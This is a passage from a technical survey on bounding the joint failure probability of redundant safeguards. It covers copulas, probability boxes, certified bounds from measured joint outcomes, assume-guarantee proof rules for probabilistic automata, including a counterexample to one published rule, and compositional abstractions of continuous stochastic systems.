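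If the safeguards differ, a verifier can prove a better bound without that assumption. Suppose fog and radio interference each occur 1% of the time and never together. A camera fails with probability 0.5 in fog, a radar fails with probability 0.5 under interference, and each fails with probability 0.0001 in all other conditions. Their marginals are still 0.0051. But in every condition at least one of them fails with probability 0.0001, so both fail together with probability at most 0.0001, whatever the dependence within each condition. This bound is 51 times better than the marginals alone can prove. The verifier needs to know that the two sensors have different weaknesses, which their separate contracts can show by listing the failure probability for each condition.

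Conditional independence can be wrong when the description of the cause is too coarse. "Bad weather" might mean a blizzard half the time and drizzle the other half, and both safeguards might always fail in a blizzard and never in drizzle. Each would still fail in bad weather with probability 0.5, but they would always fail together, so the probability of a double failure would be about 0.005 instead of 0.0025. The error grows with more safeguards. With ten, assuming conditional independence would put the probability that all fail at about 0.00001, but a blizzard would still disable all ten with probability 0.005.

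Listing blizzards and drizzle as separate conditions fixes this example without any assumption about dependence in bad weather, because each condition then determines whether each safeguard works and no unknown dependence remains. If two safeguards fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂ in some condition, assuming independence there can understate the probability that both fail by at most min(q₁, q₂) − q₁q₂. This is small when either probability is close to 0 or 1. A finer list of conditions therefore relies less on the independence assumption, but the list can become very long. Twenty shared causes with ten levels each have 10²⁰ combinations, and the world model needs a probability for each.

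### Copulas and probability boxes

So far, each component has either failed or worked, with a known probability of failure. Many risk models instead contain continuous quantities, such as costs or infection rates, whose distributions are uncertain. A probability box, or p-box, sets lower and upper limits on such a quantity's cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the quantity is at most a given value.

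Iskandar constructs p-boxes for a model of disease in imported animals. In the model, an outbreak costs between 5 and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million, and nothing else about the distribution is known. The cost is on average 5 million above its minimum, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is at least 7.5 million above the minimum is at most 5/7.5, or two thirds. The probability that the cost is at most 12.5 million is therefore between one third and 1. Doing the same for every possible cost gives the whole p-box.

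A copula describes the dependence between quantities separately from their individual distributions. It is a joint cumulative distribution function for variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. According to Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution F of two quantities with individual distribution functions F₁ and F₂ can be written as

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

for some copula C. The function C(u, v) = uv represents independence. If one safeguard fails when its variable is below q₁ and the other when its variable is below q₂, both fail with probability C(q₁, q₂). For two safeguards, only this one value of the copula affects the result.

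For rare failures, that value lies in a corner of the copula where data are usually scarce, so the choice of formula can determine the result. The popular Gaussian copula takes its dependence from a normal distribution with some correlation. If that correlation is below 1, the chance that the second component fails given that the first has failed goes to zero as failures become rarer. With a shared cause, this chance need not go to zero. In the weather example it is 49%, and it would stay near 50% if bad weather became a thousand times rarer and failures in good weather became rarer still.

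Iskandar's 2026 method lets the analyst leave the copula unspecified. It divides the probability scale of each input into slices and uses the p-box to convert every slice into an interval of possible values. Choosing one slice from each input gives a cell, and the analyst computes the smallest and largest output of the risk model within each cell. If the inputs are independent, a cell's probability is the product of its slices' probabilities. Another known copula gives different cell probabilities. If the dependence is unknown, a linear program searches all assignments of probability to cells that preserve each slice's total probability. This is Boole's program with many possible outcomes for each component instead of two.

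In the livestock model, Iskandar divided each of four inputs into 20 slices, which gave 160,000 cells. The inputs were the infection probability, the outbreak cost, and the sensitivity and specificity of the diagnostic test. When the first two inputs were independent of the last two, the probability that the expected loss exceeded 3 million was between 0 and 0.475. Allowing any dependence between the two pairs raised the upper limit to 0.525. Most of the range came from the uncertain marginals, and unknown dependence added only about a tenth. But this event may happen nearly half the time, so the result doesn't show how much unknown dependence matters when safety depends on several rare failures not coinciding.

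The computed limits also contain some numerical error. In one comparison, Iskandar replaced a Gaussian copula between sensitivity and specificity with unknown dependence, and the upper limit fell from 0.463 to 0.462, although dropping an assumption cannot narrow an exact bound. The method samples some inputs at random, and the resulting error could explain a difference of this size, but a certified bound would have to account for that error. The result also depends on finding the true extremes of the loss in every cell. In the worked case, the program evaluates only the corners of each cell, which is sound if the extremes always occur there.

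With 20 inputs and only five slices each, the method would need 5²⁰ cells, or about 95 trillion. Iskandar suggests examining a sparse selection of them, but has not yet worked out how large an error this would introduce.

An analyst may also know the copula only approximately. An imprecise copula is a pair of functions that bound the true copula from below and above. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses such pairs to bound the probability that a neural network's output satisfies a linear safety condition. A network's inputs may depend on one another in unknown ways, and the network creates further dependence because many neurons share inputs. The method propagates bounds on both the individual distributions and the copula through each layer, and the final probability bounds hold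 for every input distribution within the original bounds.

The two functions must be consistent. An early definition of imprecise copulas allowed pairs with no copula between them, and the bounds from such a pair would describe no possible distribution. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues use a later definition that excludes these pairs. Their method is so far a proof with no implementation, and the computation it requires grows exponentially. If three inputs have ten intervals each, a neuron that adds them has 1,000 intervals, and a neuron that adds three such outputs has a billion. They expect that a practical version would have to merge intervals, which would loosen the bounds.

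### When a fitted model gets worse with more data

Fitting a specific copula avoids these large programs because a few parameters then determine the entire joint distribution. However, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the resulting guarantee can become less reliable as data accumulate. Their theorem concerns the probability that all components work. Suppose the best-fitting model overstates this probability by a fixed amount Δ. The bootstrap, which refits the model to random resamples of the data, gives a lower confidence bound slightly below the model's value. The gap between the bound and the model's value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of observations grows, while Δ stays the same. Eventually the gap is smaller than Δ, and the lower bound is above the true probability almost every time.

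They give an example with three components that each work 60% of the time, where any two work together 46.5% of the time. A Gaussian copula with these probabilities implies that all three work together 39.2% of the time. But the argument for three components above applies to working as well as to failing, and it gives a lower limit for this probability of 2 × 0.465 − 0.6, or about 33.0%. In the distribution that reaches this limit, all three components fail 26.5% of the time, each pair works without the third 13.5% of the time, and no component ever works alone. An analysis that uses only single and pair probabilities cannot distinguish this distribution from the Gaussian one.

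Bhardwaj and colleagues then simulated data from both distributions and checked how often the 95% lower bound was really below the true probability:

| Simulated missions | Gaussian bound, data from the other distribution | Gaussian bound, Gaussian data | Bound from Boole's program, either data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% | 100% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% | 100% |

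(An earlier version of their paper reported a similar collapse with Gaussian data, where the theorem rules it out. They corrected this by constructing the second distribution.)

The example is a worst case, chosen so that the true probability is as low as the pairs allow. It proves that fitting the pairs well does not guarantee a valid bound, but it does not show how often real components behave this way. A model that underestimated the true probability would give a loose bound instead of a false one. In this example, an analyst who looked at all three components together would discover the problem at once, because the two distributions give different probabilities that all three work.

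### A certificate from measured joint outcomes

The bound in the last column of the table allows for every joint distribution compatible with the measurements. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate how often each component works and how often various groups of components work together. They put an exact confidence interval around each estimate, dividing the permitted 5% error among the intervals. Boole's program then finds the lowest probability of joint success among the distributions that fit those intervals. If every interval contains the true value, the true distribution is one of these, so the minimum cannot exceed the true probability.

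This was tested on four AI agents running the same model. All four worked on the same task in each of 717 missions, and all four succeeded in 53.3% of them.

| Measurements | Limits if the estimates were exact | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 single and 6 pair rates | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Also 4 triple rates | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

Adding the four triples raised the certified lower bound from 0.2455 to 0.4116. With the triples included, exact estimates would determine the joint success probability to within 0.007 (middle column), so most of the gap between 0.4116 and 0.533 comes from having only 717 missions rather than from unknown dependence. More data would reduce this gap, whereas it made the fitted Gaussian model's guarantee worse.

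Measuring more rates can lower the certified bound, because each additional rate takes a share of the permitted error, which widens all the intervals. The tester can prevent this by choosing the largest set of rates in advance and dividing the error among all the rates in it from the start. For the ten single and pair rates, this precaution lowers the bound from 0.2455 to 0.2357.

For these data, testing the whole system directly gives a better bound. The agents all succeeded in 382 of the 717 missions, which gives a standard 95% lower bound of about 0.50. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend the direct bound whenever the whole system has run end to end. Their program is for cases in which only smaller groups of components have run together. The experiment shows that data on triples can give a bound reasonably close to the one from directly testing four agents, but not how close it would be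 with fifty agents, for which the program would have 2⁵⁰ unknowns. The researchers suggest certifying parts of a large system and then combining the certificates, but they do not measure how much looser the resulting bound would be.

The certificate assumes that missions are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked the order of the missions for signs of dependence and found that its effect was equivalent to losing at most 13% of the sample. Allowing for the loss of a third of the sample would lower the four-agent bound from 0.4116 to 0.3847. A new model version, a different mix of tasks or a rearrangement of the agents would require new measurements.

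The agents in this experiment failed often, so a few hundred missions contained plenty of joint outcomes. Rare failures are much harder to measure. In the plant with 50 pairs of safeguards, suppose the 5% error is divided equally among the pairs. Certifying that each pair fails together with probability below 10⁻⁶ would then take about 6.9 million joint trials of every pair, with no double failures. Where so many trials are impractical, the limit on each pair's probability of failing together has to come from a proof about how the two safeguards work, including everything they share.

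## Proof rules for components that interact

A proof about two interacting safeguards needs a model of what each one does step by step and how its steps affect the other. Most rules for such proofs use probabilistic automata, which Roberto Segala developed in the 1990s for randomised programs that run at the same time. With these rules, a verifier can sometimes multiply failure probabilities without measuring how often the components fail together. Whether that is justified depends on what the probabilities in the automata mean.

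### Automata, schedulers and composition

A probabilistic automaton is a state machine with both random transitions and choices left open. Each transition has a label, such as "warn" or "shutdown", and a probability distribution over the next states. When several transitions leave the same state, no probabilities are given for which one is taken. A scheduler chooses among them, possibly at random, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Together, an automaton and a scheduler form an ordinary random process in which every event has a probability. Verifiers usually want a bound that holds for every scheduler, because the open choices represent things like the order in which messages arrive or what a user does next.

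When two automata run in parallel, a state of the composition is a pair of states, one from each component. If a label belongs to both components, both must take a transition with that label at the same time. If it belongs to only one, that component moves and the other stays in its current state. When both move, the probability of each new pair of states is the product of the two components' probabilities of reaching their new states.

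Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2010), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, give an example with two components, essentially a sensor and a device. When the sensor detects a fault, it should send the device a warning and then an order to shut down, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. The device always shuts down correctly if it has received the warning, but fails with probability 0.1 if it hasn't. The model has no nondeterministic choices, so the system has a single failure probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

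An engineer might instead know only that 20% of warnings go missing and that 10% of devices could not cope with an unwarned shutdown. These two marginal probabilities allow a failure probability of up to 0.1, because all the weak devices might be in places where the warning goes missing. The automata exclude this possibility because, in the device's automaton, 0.1 is the probability of failure from the state in which the shutdown order arrives without a warning. It is therefore the probability that the device fails given that the sensor has already failed.

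The real device may not behave like that. Suppose the power supply dips with probability 0.1, and a dip always suppresses the warning and always makes an unwarned shutdown fail. When there is no dip, the sensor skips one warning in nine and the device never fails. Overall, 20% of warnings still go missing and 10% of devices would still fail an unwarned shutdown, but the system now fails with probability 0.1. A modeller who put the two overall rates into separate automata would calculate 0.02. To get 0.1, the modeller has to add the power supply as a third automaton and have the other two share its "dip" label.

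Two composed components can be dependent over a whole run, because they can influence each other through shared labels and a third component can influence both. But given the current joint state and the chosen transition, their next random moves are independent. The composed model therefore has a common cause of failure only if the modeller adds one.

### The asymmetric rule

The composed automaton is small in this example, but it can become too large to build as components are added, so Kwiatkowska and colleagues developed rules for proving a bound without it. The rules use statements of the form "under every scheduler for which the assumption A holds with probability at least p_A, the guarantee G holds with probability at least p_G". These statements differ slightly from the contracts for the braking system because the assumption has its own probability. The bound p_G applies to the probability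 of G over all runs, including those in which A fails.

The simplest rule is asymmetric, since it makes an assumption about only one of the two components. It has two premises:

1. Under every scheduler, the first component satisfies A with probability at least p_A.
2. Under every scheduler for which A holds with probability at least p_A, the second component satisfies G with probability at least p_G.

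It follows that the composition satisfies G with probability at least p_G under every scheduler.

Both A and G must be safety properties, which require that some bad sequence of labels never occurs. A small automaton called a monitor can read the labels and enter an error state as soon as the bad sequence is complete. For the sensor and the device, A requires that no shutdown order comes before a warning, and G requires that the device never fails. The sensor satisfies A with probability 0.8, so the first premise holds.

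The second premise concerns the device alone. Without the sensor, nothing determines whether a warning arrives, so the scheduler chooses. Suppose it sends the warning first with probability y and an unwarned shutdown order with probability 1 − y. The device then fails with probability 0.1(1 − y). The assumption requires y to be at least 0.8, so the device fails with probability at most 0.02. The rule therefore proves that the system works with probability at least 0.98, and this bound is exact in this example.

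Running the same calculation backwards shows how reliable the sensor has to be. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2013), in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, plot the whole trade-off, which here is the line p_G = 0.9 + 0.1p_A. If the system only has to work with probability 0.97, an assumption of p_A = 0.7 is enough, so the sensor may skip up to 30% of its warnings.

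### Checking the second premise by linear programming

A verification tool tests the second premise by searching for a counterexample, a scheduler that satisfies A often enough but violates G too often. Searching for one scheduler that meets several probability targets is called multi-objective model checking, and it reduces to a linear program. Each variable in the linear program is the expected number of times the scheduler takes one transition of the second component combined with its monitors. The constraints prevent a run from leaving a state more often than it enters it, counting the start as one entry. Another inequality limits the probability of reaching A's error state to at most 1 − p_A.

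For the device, only two unknowns matter: the probability w that the warning comes first and the probability u of an unwarned shutdown. The program is

maximise 0.1u, subject to u ≤ 0.2, w + u ≤ 1 and w, u ≥ 0

and its answer is 0.02. The size of such a program depends on the second component and the monitors. The first component enters only through the number p_A, so the method saves most when a large component can be replaced by a small monitor.

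Boole's linear program, which bounds the probability of a combined event from its marginals, is a special case of this. In the corresponding automaton, the scheduler decides at the start whether the warning will go missing and whether the device is weak. Two assumptions limit the probabilities of these events to 0.2 and 0.1. The scheduler can make the device weak only when the warning is missing, so the maximum probability of both is 0.1, the Fréchet limit. The same method gives 0.02 if the modeller makes the device's weakness a random transition from the unwarned state instead of leaving it to the scheduler.

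A verifier can apply the rule repeatedly to a chain of components. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) describe a sender that has a collision with probability below 0.1. If collisions are that rare, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and if broadcasts are that frequent, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The verifier can conclude that, with all three components running together, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. The three numbers don't need to be added or multiplied, because each check already accounts for failures earlier in the chain.

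### Why the rule is sound

The proof depends on projecting a scheduler for the whole system onto one component, such as the sensor. Given the sensor's history, each of its possible next transitions has a conditional probability in the whole system. These probabilities define a scheduler for the sensor alone, which is the projection. By a lemma from Segala's thesis, any event described by the sensor's labels has the same probability under the projection as in the whole system.

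Any scheduler for the composition can be projected onto each component. By the first premise, the projection onto the first component satisfies A with probability at least p_A, so the composition does too. The projection onto the second component then satisfies A with the same probability as the composition. (If A uses labels that this component lacks, the verifier first adds them as transitions that leave its state unchanged.) By the second premise, this projection satisfies G with probability at least p_G, and so does the composition. The proof does not require A and G to be independent.

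A projection can stop, because one component may wait forever for a label that the other never offers. This is harmless for safety properties, since nothing bad can happen after a run stops, but it matters for properties such as "the device eventually shuts down". For such properties, Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider only fair schedulers, under which every component keeps moving with probability 1. Mertens and colleagues also changed the definition of a safety property to include runs that stop, because the 2013 definition covered only infinite runs, which caused technical problems.

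### The circular rule

Sometimes the first component satisfies the assumption made about it, A₁, only if the second component satisfies some property A₂. The circular rule covers this case with three premises: the second component satisfies A₂ in any environment, the first satisfies A₁ given A₂, and the second satisfies G given A₁. If these hold, the composition satisfies G.

Suppose the sensor can send a warning only after the device reports that it is ready, which happens with probability 0.95. The sensor still skips 20% of the warnings it could send, so a warning arrives with probability at least 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the device fails 10% of unwarned shutdowns whatever has happened before, the system fails with probability at most 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.024. The reasoning starts from a fact about the device that needs no assumption, so it is not circular, despite the rule's name.

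Kwiatkowska and colleagues also have rules for expected costs, which are simpler because averages add up even when the components are dependent. In one of their examples, a machine must do two jobs. A slow job takes 3 seconds. A fast attempt takes 1 second but fails one time in ten and has to be repeated, so a fast job takes 10/9 seconds on average. The controller requests half a slow job on average. Two fast jobs would take 20/9 seconds, and making one of them slow adds 17/9, so the expected total is at most 20/9 + 17/18 = 19/6 seconds, or about 3.2. The verifier needs to know only the average number of slow jobs the controller requests, not when they occur.

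### Guarantees in every state and guarantees on average

For redundant safeguards, averages are not enough. Let F₁ and F₂ be the events that the first and second safeguards fail. By the chain rule of probability,

P(F₁ and F₂) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁)

Suppose that from any state meeting its contract's assumption, the second safeguard fails with probability at most u, whatever happened before. If every state in which the first safeguard has failed meets that assumption, then P(F₂ given F₁) is an average of probabilities that are all at most u, so it is also at most u. The probability that both fail is then at most P(F₁) × u. With more safeguards, the verifier multiplies by one such limit for each, without having to assume that the failures are independent.

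But if the contract says only that the second safeguard fails with probability q₂ on average over some set of test cases, its failures may be concentrated in the cases where the first one fails. Then P(F₂ given F₁) can be as high as 1, and the verifier is left with the Fréchet limit. There are also useful cases in between. Let the first safeguard fail with probability 0.001:

| What the contract proves about the second safeguard | Limit on both failing |
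|---|---|
| Fails with probability at most 0.001 in every state | 0.000001 |
| At most 0.001 on average and 0.01 in every state | 0.00001 |
| At most 0.001 on average and 0.5 in every state | 0.0005 |
| At most 0.001 on average | 0.001 |

Even a weak limit on the failure probability in the worst state is useful. In the weather example, where each safeguard fails with probability 0.0051 overall and 0.5 in bad weather, this reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.0051 × 0.5, or about 0.0025, on the probability that both fail.

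The guarantee is hard to establish in states that rarely occur. To show at 95% confidence that the second safeguard fails with probability below 0.001 after the first has failed, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in such states without a failure. If these states occur once in 1,000 ordinary trials, the tester must run about 3 million ordinary trials. Testing the pair directly for a failure probability of one in a million takes just as many, so splitting the system into parts does not reduce the number of trials.

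Disabling the first safeguard on purpose would reduce the number of trials, but it would not test the second safeguard under the conditions that make the first one fail. Unplugging a car's camera on a clear day shows how well the radar works without the camera in clear weather. When spray from a lorry blinds the camera, the radar has to work in the same spray. A proof can cover such states without waiting for them to occur, provided the world model includes the spray and describes how it affects the radar.

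The contract's assumption may also exclude the conditions in which the other component fails. If a radar's contract assumes visibility of at least 50 metres, it guarantees nothing when thicker fog has disabled the camera. An engineer who finds a failure probability of 0.001 in each sensor's contract could multiply the two without noticing that the radar's figure does not apply in that fog.

For components in series, the distinction makes almost no difference, because the union bound is nearly as strong as multiplication when failures are rare.

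### A product rule that fails

The distinction between states and averages also reveals an error in one of the published rules. Kwiatkowska and colleagues added this rule for components that have no labels in common, because their other rules cannot use the components' independence and so give poor bounds. The rule applies when one component satisfies G₁ with probability at least p₁ and the other satisfies G₂ with probability at least p₂, each under its own assumption. Its conclusion is that at least one of G₁ and G₂ holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, or equivalently that both are violated with probability at most (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

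The rule is correct if there are no assumptions. In that case, each component has a maximum probability of failure, over all schedulers, from its current state. When one component moves, its maximum cannot rise on average and the other's stays the same, so the product of the two cannot rise on average either. The initial product is therefore an upper bound on the probability that both components fail, even if the scheduler bases its choices for one component on the behavior of the other.

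The rule can give a false bound when it is used with assumptions. Suppose each of two components has an open choice between working and failing, and let its assumption and guarantee both be that it works with probability at least 0.8. The premises are then trivially true, and the rule gives an upper bound of 0.04 on the probability that both components fail. But a scheduler for the whole system can make the first component fail with probability 0.2, and then make the second fail exactly when the first has. Both assumptions still hold, and the probability that both components fail is 0.2.

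The proof wrongly treats the probability of a double failure as the product of the probabilities under the two projections. With no common labels, the components' random transitions are independent, but the same scheduler makes the nondeterministic choices for both. Mertens and colleagues use the same step when they extend this rule to automata with uncertain probabilities, so the counterexample applies to their version too. The asymmetric and circular rules are unaffected because they do not multiply projected probabilities.

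### Contract theories

Other researchers have developed general theories of contracts, in which a component satisfies its contract with at least some probability, called its level. Benoît Delahaye and Benoît Caillaud's 2008 theory multiplies the levels of components that share no random inputs. In a later version with Axel Legay, two components with levels α and β satisfy their combined contract at a level of at least α + β − 1, which is the Fréchet lower bound and holds for any dependence. Both results bound the probability that every component meets its contract, so neither accounts for redundancy.

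Hampus and Nyberg (2024) developed a theory for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. According to Mertens and colleagues, the theory covers probabilistic and non-probabilistic behaviour and includes a deductive system for proving probabilistic properties.

In 2026, Bensalem and co-authors proposed layered contracts for agents built on language models. The probabilities in these contracts will usually have to be averages over test runs, because nobody has a list of a language model's states from which to prove a limit for each. If every layer has to work, a designer can still add up the layers' failure probabilities. But if one layer is meant to catch another's mistakes, the designer needs to know how well it does on the inputs that caused those mistakes, which an average over ordinary inputs does not show.

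### True bounds that the rules cannot prove

A proof rule is complete if, whenever its conclusion is true, some assumption lets the rule prove it. In 2010, Kwiatkowska and colleagues left open how far their rules are complete. A guessing game shows that the asymmetric rule is incomplete.

One component guesses heads or tails, and a scheduler chooses the guess. The other component then tosses a fair coin and announces the result. The system fails if the guess is right. Since the guess comes before the toss, no scheduler can make the system fail with probability above 1/2.

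One assumption the rule can use is that the coin announces heads with probability at most 1/2 and tails with probability at most 1/2. In the second premise, the guesser runs without the coin, so the scheduler controls both the guess and the announcement. The scheduler can guess and announce heads half the time, and guess and announce tails otherwise. The assumption then holds, but every guess is right. No other assumption about the coin's labels would help, because this scheduler produces the same announcements, with the same probabilities, as a real coin. The best bound the rule can prove is therefore 1.

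The proof works if the components swap roles. The assumption is then that the guess comes before the toss, which is certain to hold, and the second premise concerns the coin. The toss is now a random transition that the scheduler cannot influence, so the bound is 1/2. In a larger system, where each component makes random choices that the other could exploit, an order that works may be harder to find.

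A verifier can find out how loose a bound might be without knowing the true value. The linear program also produces the worst scheduler for the second component. Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggest fixing the second component's behaviour to follow this scheduler and composing it with the real first component. The system can actually behave this way, so the resulting failure probability is a lower bound on the worst case. In the guessing game, this gives 1/2, so the verifier would know that the true worst case lies between 1/2 and 1.

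The assumption about the coin fails because it describes only what the coin outputs and how often. Komuravelli and colleagues (2012) use a whole automaton as the assumption, which can also describe when each random choice happens. Their rule relies on strong simulation. One automaton simulates another if it can match each of the other's transitions with one that has the same label and gives at least as much probability to the matching states. The first can then do everything the second can, and perhaps more, so an upper bound on the probability of a bad event in the first also holds for the second.

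Let N₁ and N₂ be the components, N_A the assumption and N_G a description of acceptable behaviour for the whole system. If N_A simulates N₁, and N_G simulates the composition of N₂ with N_A, then N_G simulates the composition of N₁ and N₂. Mertens and colleagues prove that this rule is complete by taking N₁ itself as the assumption. But the second check then involves the entire system, so this choice saves no work. Completeness guarantees that a suitable assumption exists, but not that there is one much smaller than N₁. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also caution that simulation relations often distinguish too finely between automata to save much work in practice.

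### Uncertain probabilities

All these rules assume that the modeller knows the probability of each random transition. Mertens and colleagues, who published a first version of their work in 2025, showed that the asymmetric and circular rules also hold for parametric automata, in which the probabilities are formulas containing unknown parameters, such as the rate of interference on a network. If each premise holds for a certain range of parameter values, the conclusion holds for all values common to those ranges.

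The resulting range can be too narrow. In one of their examples, the compositional proof covers values of a parameter p only up to 0.1, although the property holds for every p up to 1/9, whatever the value of the other parameter. They also prove that if increasing a parameter never lowers the probability of some event in either component, it never lowers that probability in the composition, provided the change does not add or remove any possible transitions. A verifier can then check only one end of the parameter's range.

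Two components can share a parameter, which is a natural way to describe two safeguards from the same factory with the same unknown failure rate. But for any fixed value of the parameter, the composition still multiplies the probabilities of their random choices, so the model would need a separate part to represent a defective batch that makes both safeguards fail on the same day.

Robust automata represent uncertainty by giving each transition a set of permitted distributions. An imaginary player called nature picks one of them whenever the transition occurs. Mertens and colleagues found that the asymmetric rule can fail for these automata in three situations.

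The rule can fail if nature is memoryless, meaning that it must make the same choice every time a state is visited. Suppose a component passes through one state twice, and a disaster occurs exactly when it goes left the first time and right the second. The probability q of going left is between 0.1 and 0.9. For the component alone, nature must use the same q at both visits, so the probability of disaster is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. In the composition, the other component may have changed state between the visits, so the two visits can occur in different joint states. Nature can then choose a probability of 0.9 for left at the first visit and 0.9 for right at the second, which raises the probability of disaster to 0.81.

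Gaps in the set of permitted distributions can also make the analysis unsound. Suppose a component goes left with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, with nothing in between allowed, and its partner has already tossed a fair coin. A disaster happens if the component goes left after heads or right after tails. In the composition, the probability of going left can depend on the coin. It can be 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, which gives the disaster probability 0.9. The component's own analysis assumes only that a disaster on the left and a disaster on the right each have probability at most 0.5. It must use a single value that doesn't depend on the coin, so one of the two directions has probability only 0.1, and the analysis gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is false. If every value from 0.1 to 0.9 were allowed, the value could be 0.5, and the bound would be 1, which is loose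 but sound.

The third problem comes from a common simplification for automata whose probabilities are intervals, which gives each pair of next states its own interval and ignores the connections between them. In one example, a component enters a dangerous state with probability at most 0.9, but the intervals for the pairs allow this probability to total 0.95. A guarantee that the rule proves from the components can therefore be false for the simplified model, although it still holds for the exact composition if nature has memory.

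The rules are sound if nature has memory and the sets of distributions are convex, meaning any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. Composition can destroy convexity, so Mertens and colleagues add the missing mixtures to the composed automaton. No one has implemented any of this yet, and checking the premises would require efficient multi-objective algorithms for uncertain models.

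These mixtures allow some dependence between components. Suppose each of two safeguards fails with a probability between 0 and 0.01. A mixture can set both probabilities to 0 half the time and to 0.01 otherwise. Each safeguard then fails with probability 0.005, and both fail together with probability 0.00005, twice the product of their separate probabilities. The probability of a double failure still can't exceed 0.01², or one in 10,000, because neither safeguard fails with probability above 0.01 in any state. If the intervals ran from 0 to 1, mixtures could produce any joint distribution.

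## Proofs for continuous models with many dimensions

The rules for finite automata need a list of states, but a temperature or a speed can take any value in a range. Verifiers usually replace a continuous model with a finite one that behaves almost the same way, and then have to bound the difference between the two.

### Grids and their error

To build the finite model, a verifier divides the safe range of each variable into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and one point in it represents the whole cell. The probability of moving from one cell to another is the probability that the continuous model, started at the first cell's point, lands in the second cell. One extra state represents everything outside the safe range. A model checker can then work backwards from the last time step to compute the probability of staying safe throughout.

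Dividing each variable's range into only ten intervals gives 10⁶ cells in 6 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20, and ten intervals are often far too few. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar, 2015) gives an example in which a variable must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps, while each step adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.2. The paper's bound on the error is about 121 times the interval width. Ten intervals of width 0.2 therefore give an error bound of about 24, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.2 takes about 1,200 intervals.

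For models in which each variable directly affects only a few others, Soudjani and colleagues use a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a finite model with a separate table for each variable, which gives the probabilities of its next value and depends only on the variables that influence it. If the cells fit the safe region exactly, the error in the probability of staying safe for T steps is at most

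T × (O₁δ₁ + … + Oₙδₙ)

where δᵢ is the width of variable i's intervals and Oᵢ measures how strongly variable i influences the next values of all the variables. The bound grows linearly with the horizon and with the strength of the coupling, and each new variable adds one term. In a linear model with normal noise, it is also inversely proportional to the variance of the noise. Models with very little noise therefore need very fine grids.

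Soudjani and colleagues compared this method with a grid over the whole model for a chain of variables, each of which receives its own old value, its predecessor's old value and some noise. For eight variables and an error of 0.2, they calculated these costs:

| | Grid over the whole model | Dynamic Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored probabilities | 3.5 × 10¹²⁸ | 4.2 × 10¹³ |
| Arithmetic operations | 9.5 × 10¹²⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁴⁰ |

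The method prevents the model's description, but not its analysis, from blowing up as the number of dimensions grows. The network's tables would fit into about 340 terabytes, but a computer performing a billion operations per second would still need about 10²⁴ years for the analysis. This is because the backward computation needs the probability of staying safe from every combination of values, a function that does not split into one-variable parts even when the transition probabilities do.

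It also assumes that the noise in different variables is independent. Soudjani and colleagues allow dependence within groups of variables if the groups are independent of one another, but larger groups make the method less efficient, and a disturbance that reaches every variable puts them all in one group. If each variable also has some noise of its own, the modeller can make the shared disturbance an additional variable, much as a shared power supply can be a third automaton. The error bound remains valid, but the disturbance's O is the sum of its effects on all the other variables, so its intervals must narrow as the system grows.

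### Simulation functions and the small-gain condition

Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems*, build a separate finite model for each subsystem and prove that it stays close to the original. In the proof, the two models run side by side with the same random noise. A local simulation function S measures how far apart they are. It must satisfy two conditions for some increasing functions α and ρ and some constants κ < 1 and ψ:

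α(difference in outputs) ≤ S

average of S after one step ≤ max(κS, ρ(difference in inputs), ψ)

The inputs are the signals from other subsystems, and ψ comes from rounding to the grid. A further term for the control input is zero in the paper's examples. Because κ is below 1, two copies of a subsystem that start at different values must approach each other if nothing else disturbs them. The method therefore works only for subsystems that are stable in this sense, or that a controller can make stable.

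A difference could still grow by travelling around a loop of subsystems and coming back larger. The small-gain condition excludes this. If the gains are simple multiples, it requires their product around every loop to be less than 1. Lavaei and colleagues then define V as the largest of the local functions, after some rescaling. If V₀ is its initial value, the probability that the outputs of the whole system and its finite model differ by ε or more at some point in T steps is at most

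1 − (1 − V₀/α(ε)) × (1 − ψ/α(ε))ᵀ

A second formula covers very small values of ε. If both models start in the same state, V₀ is zero and the bound is about Tψ/α(ε), so it grows roughly in proportion to the horizon T. In the paper's examples, ψ is proportional to the square of the grid spacing, so halving the spacing divides the bound by four. The strength of the coupling does not appear in the formula, but there is no bound if it violates the small-gain condition.

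The largest example from Lavaei and colleagues is a ring of 1,000 rooms. In each step, a room exchanges heat with its two neighbours (coefficient 0.1 each), with the outside air at −1 °C (0.4), and with its heater at 50 °C (0.5 times a setting between 0 and 0.6). The grid divides the range from 19 to 21 °C into intervals of 0.005 °C, which gives 400 intervals per room and 400,000 in total, while a joint grid would have 400¹⁰⁰⁰ cells. The local function is the squared difference between the real and the abstract temperature. Its κ is 0.99, the gain from the neighbours is 0.91 and ψ is 0.00019, so every loop satisfies the small-gain condition however many rooms there are. They conclude that, with probability at least 98%, no room differs from its finite model by more than 0.5 °C over 100 steps, but their formula and constants give only about 93%.

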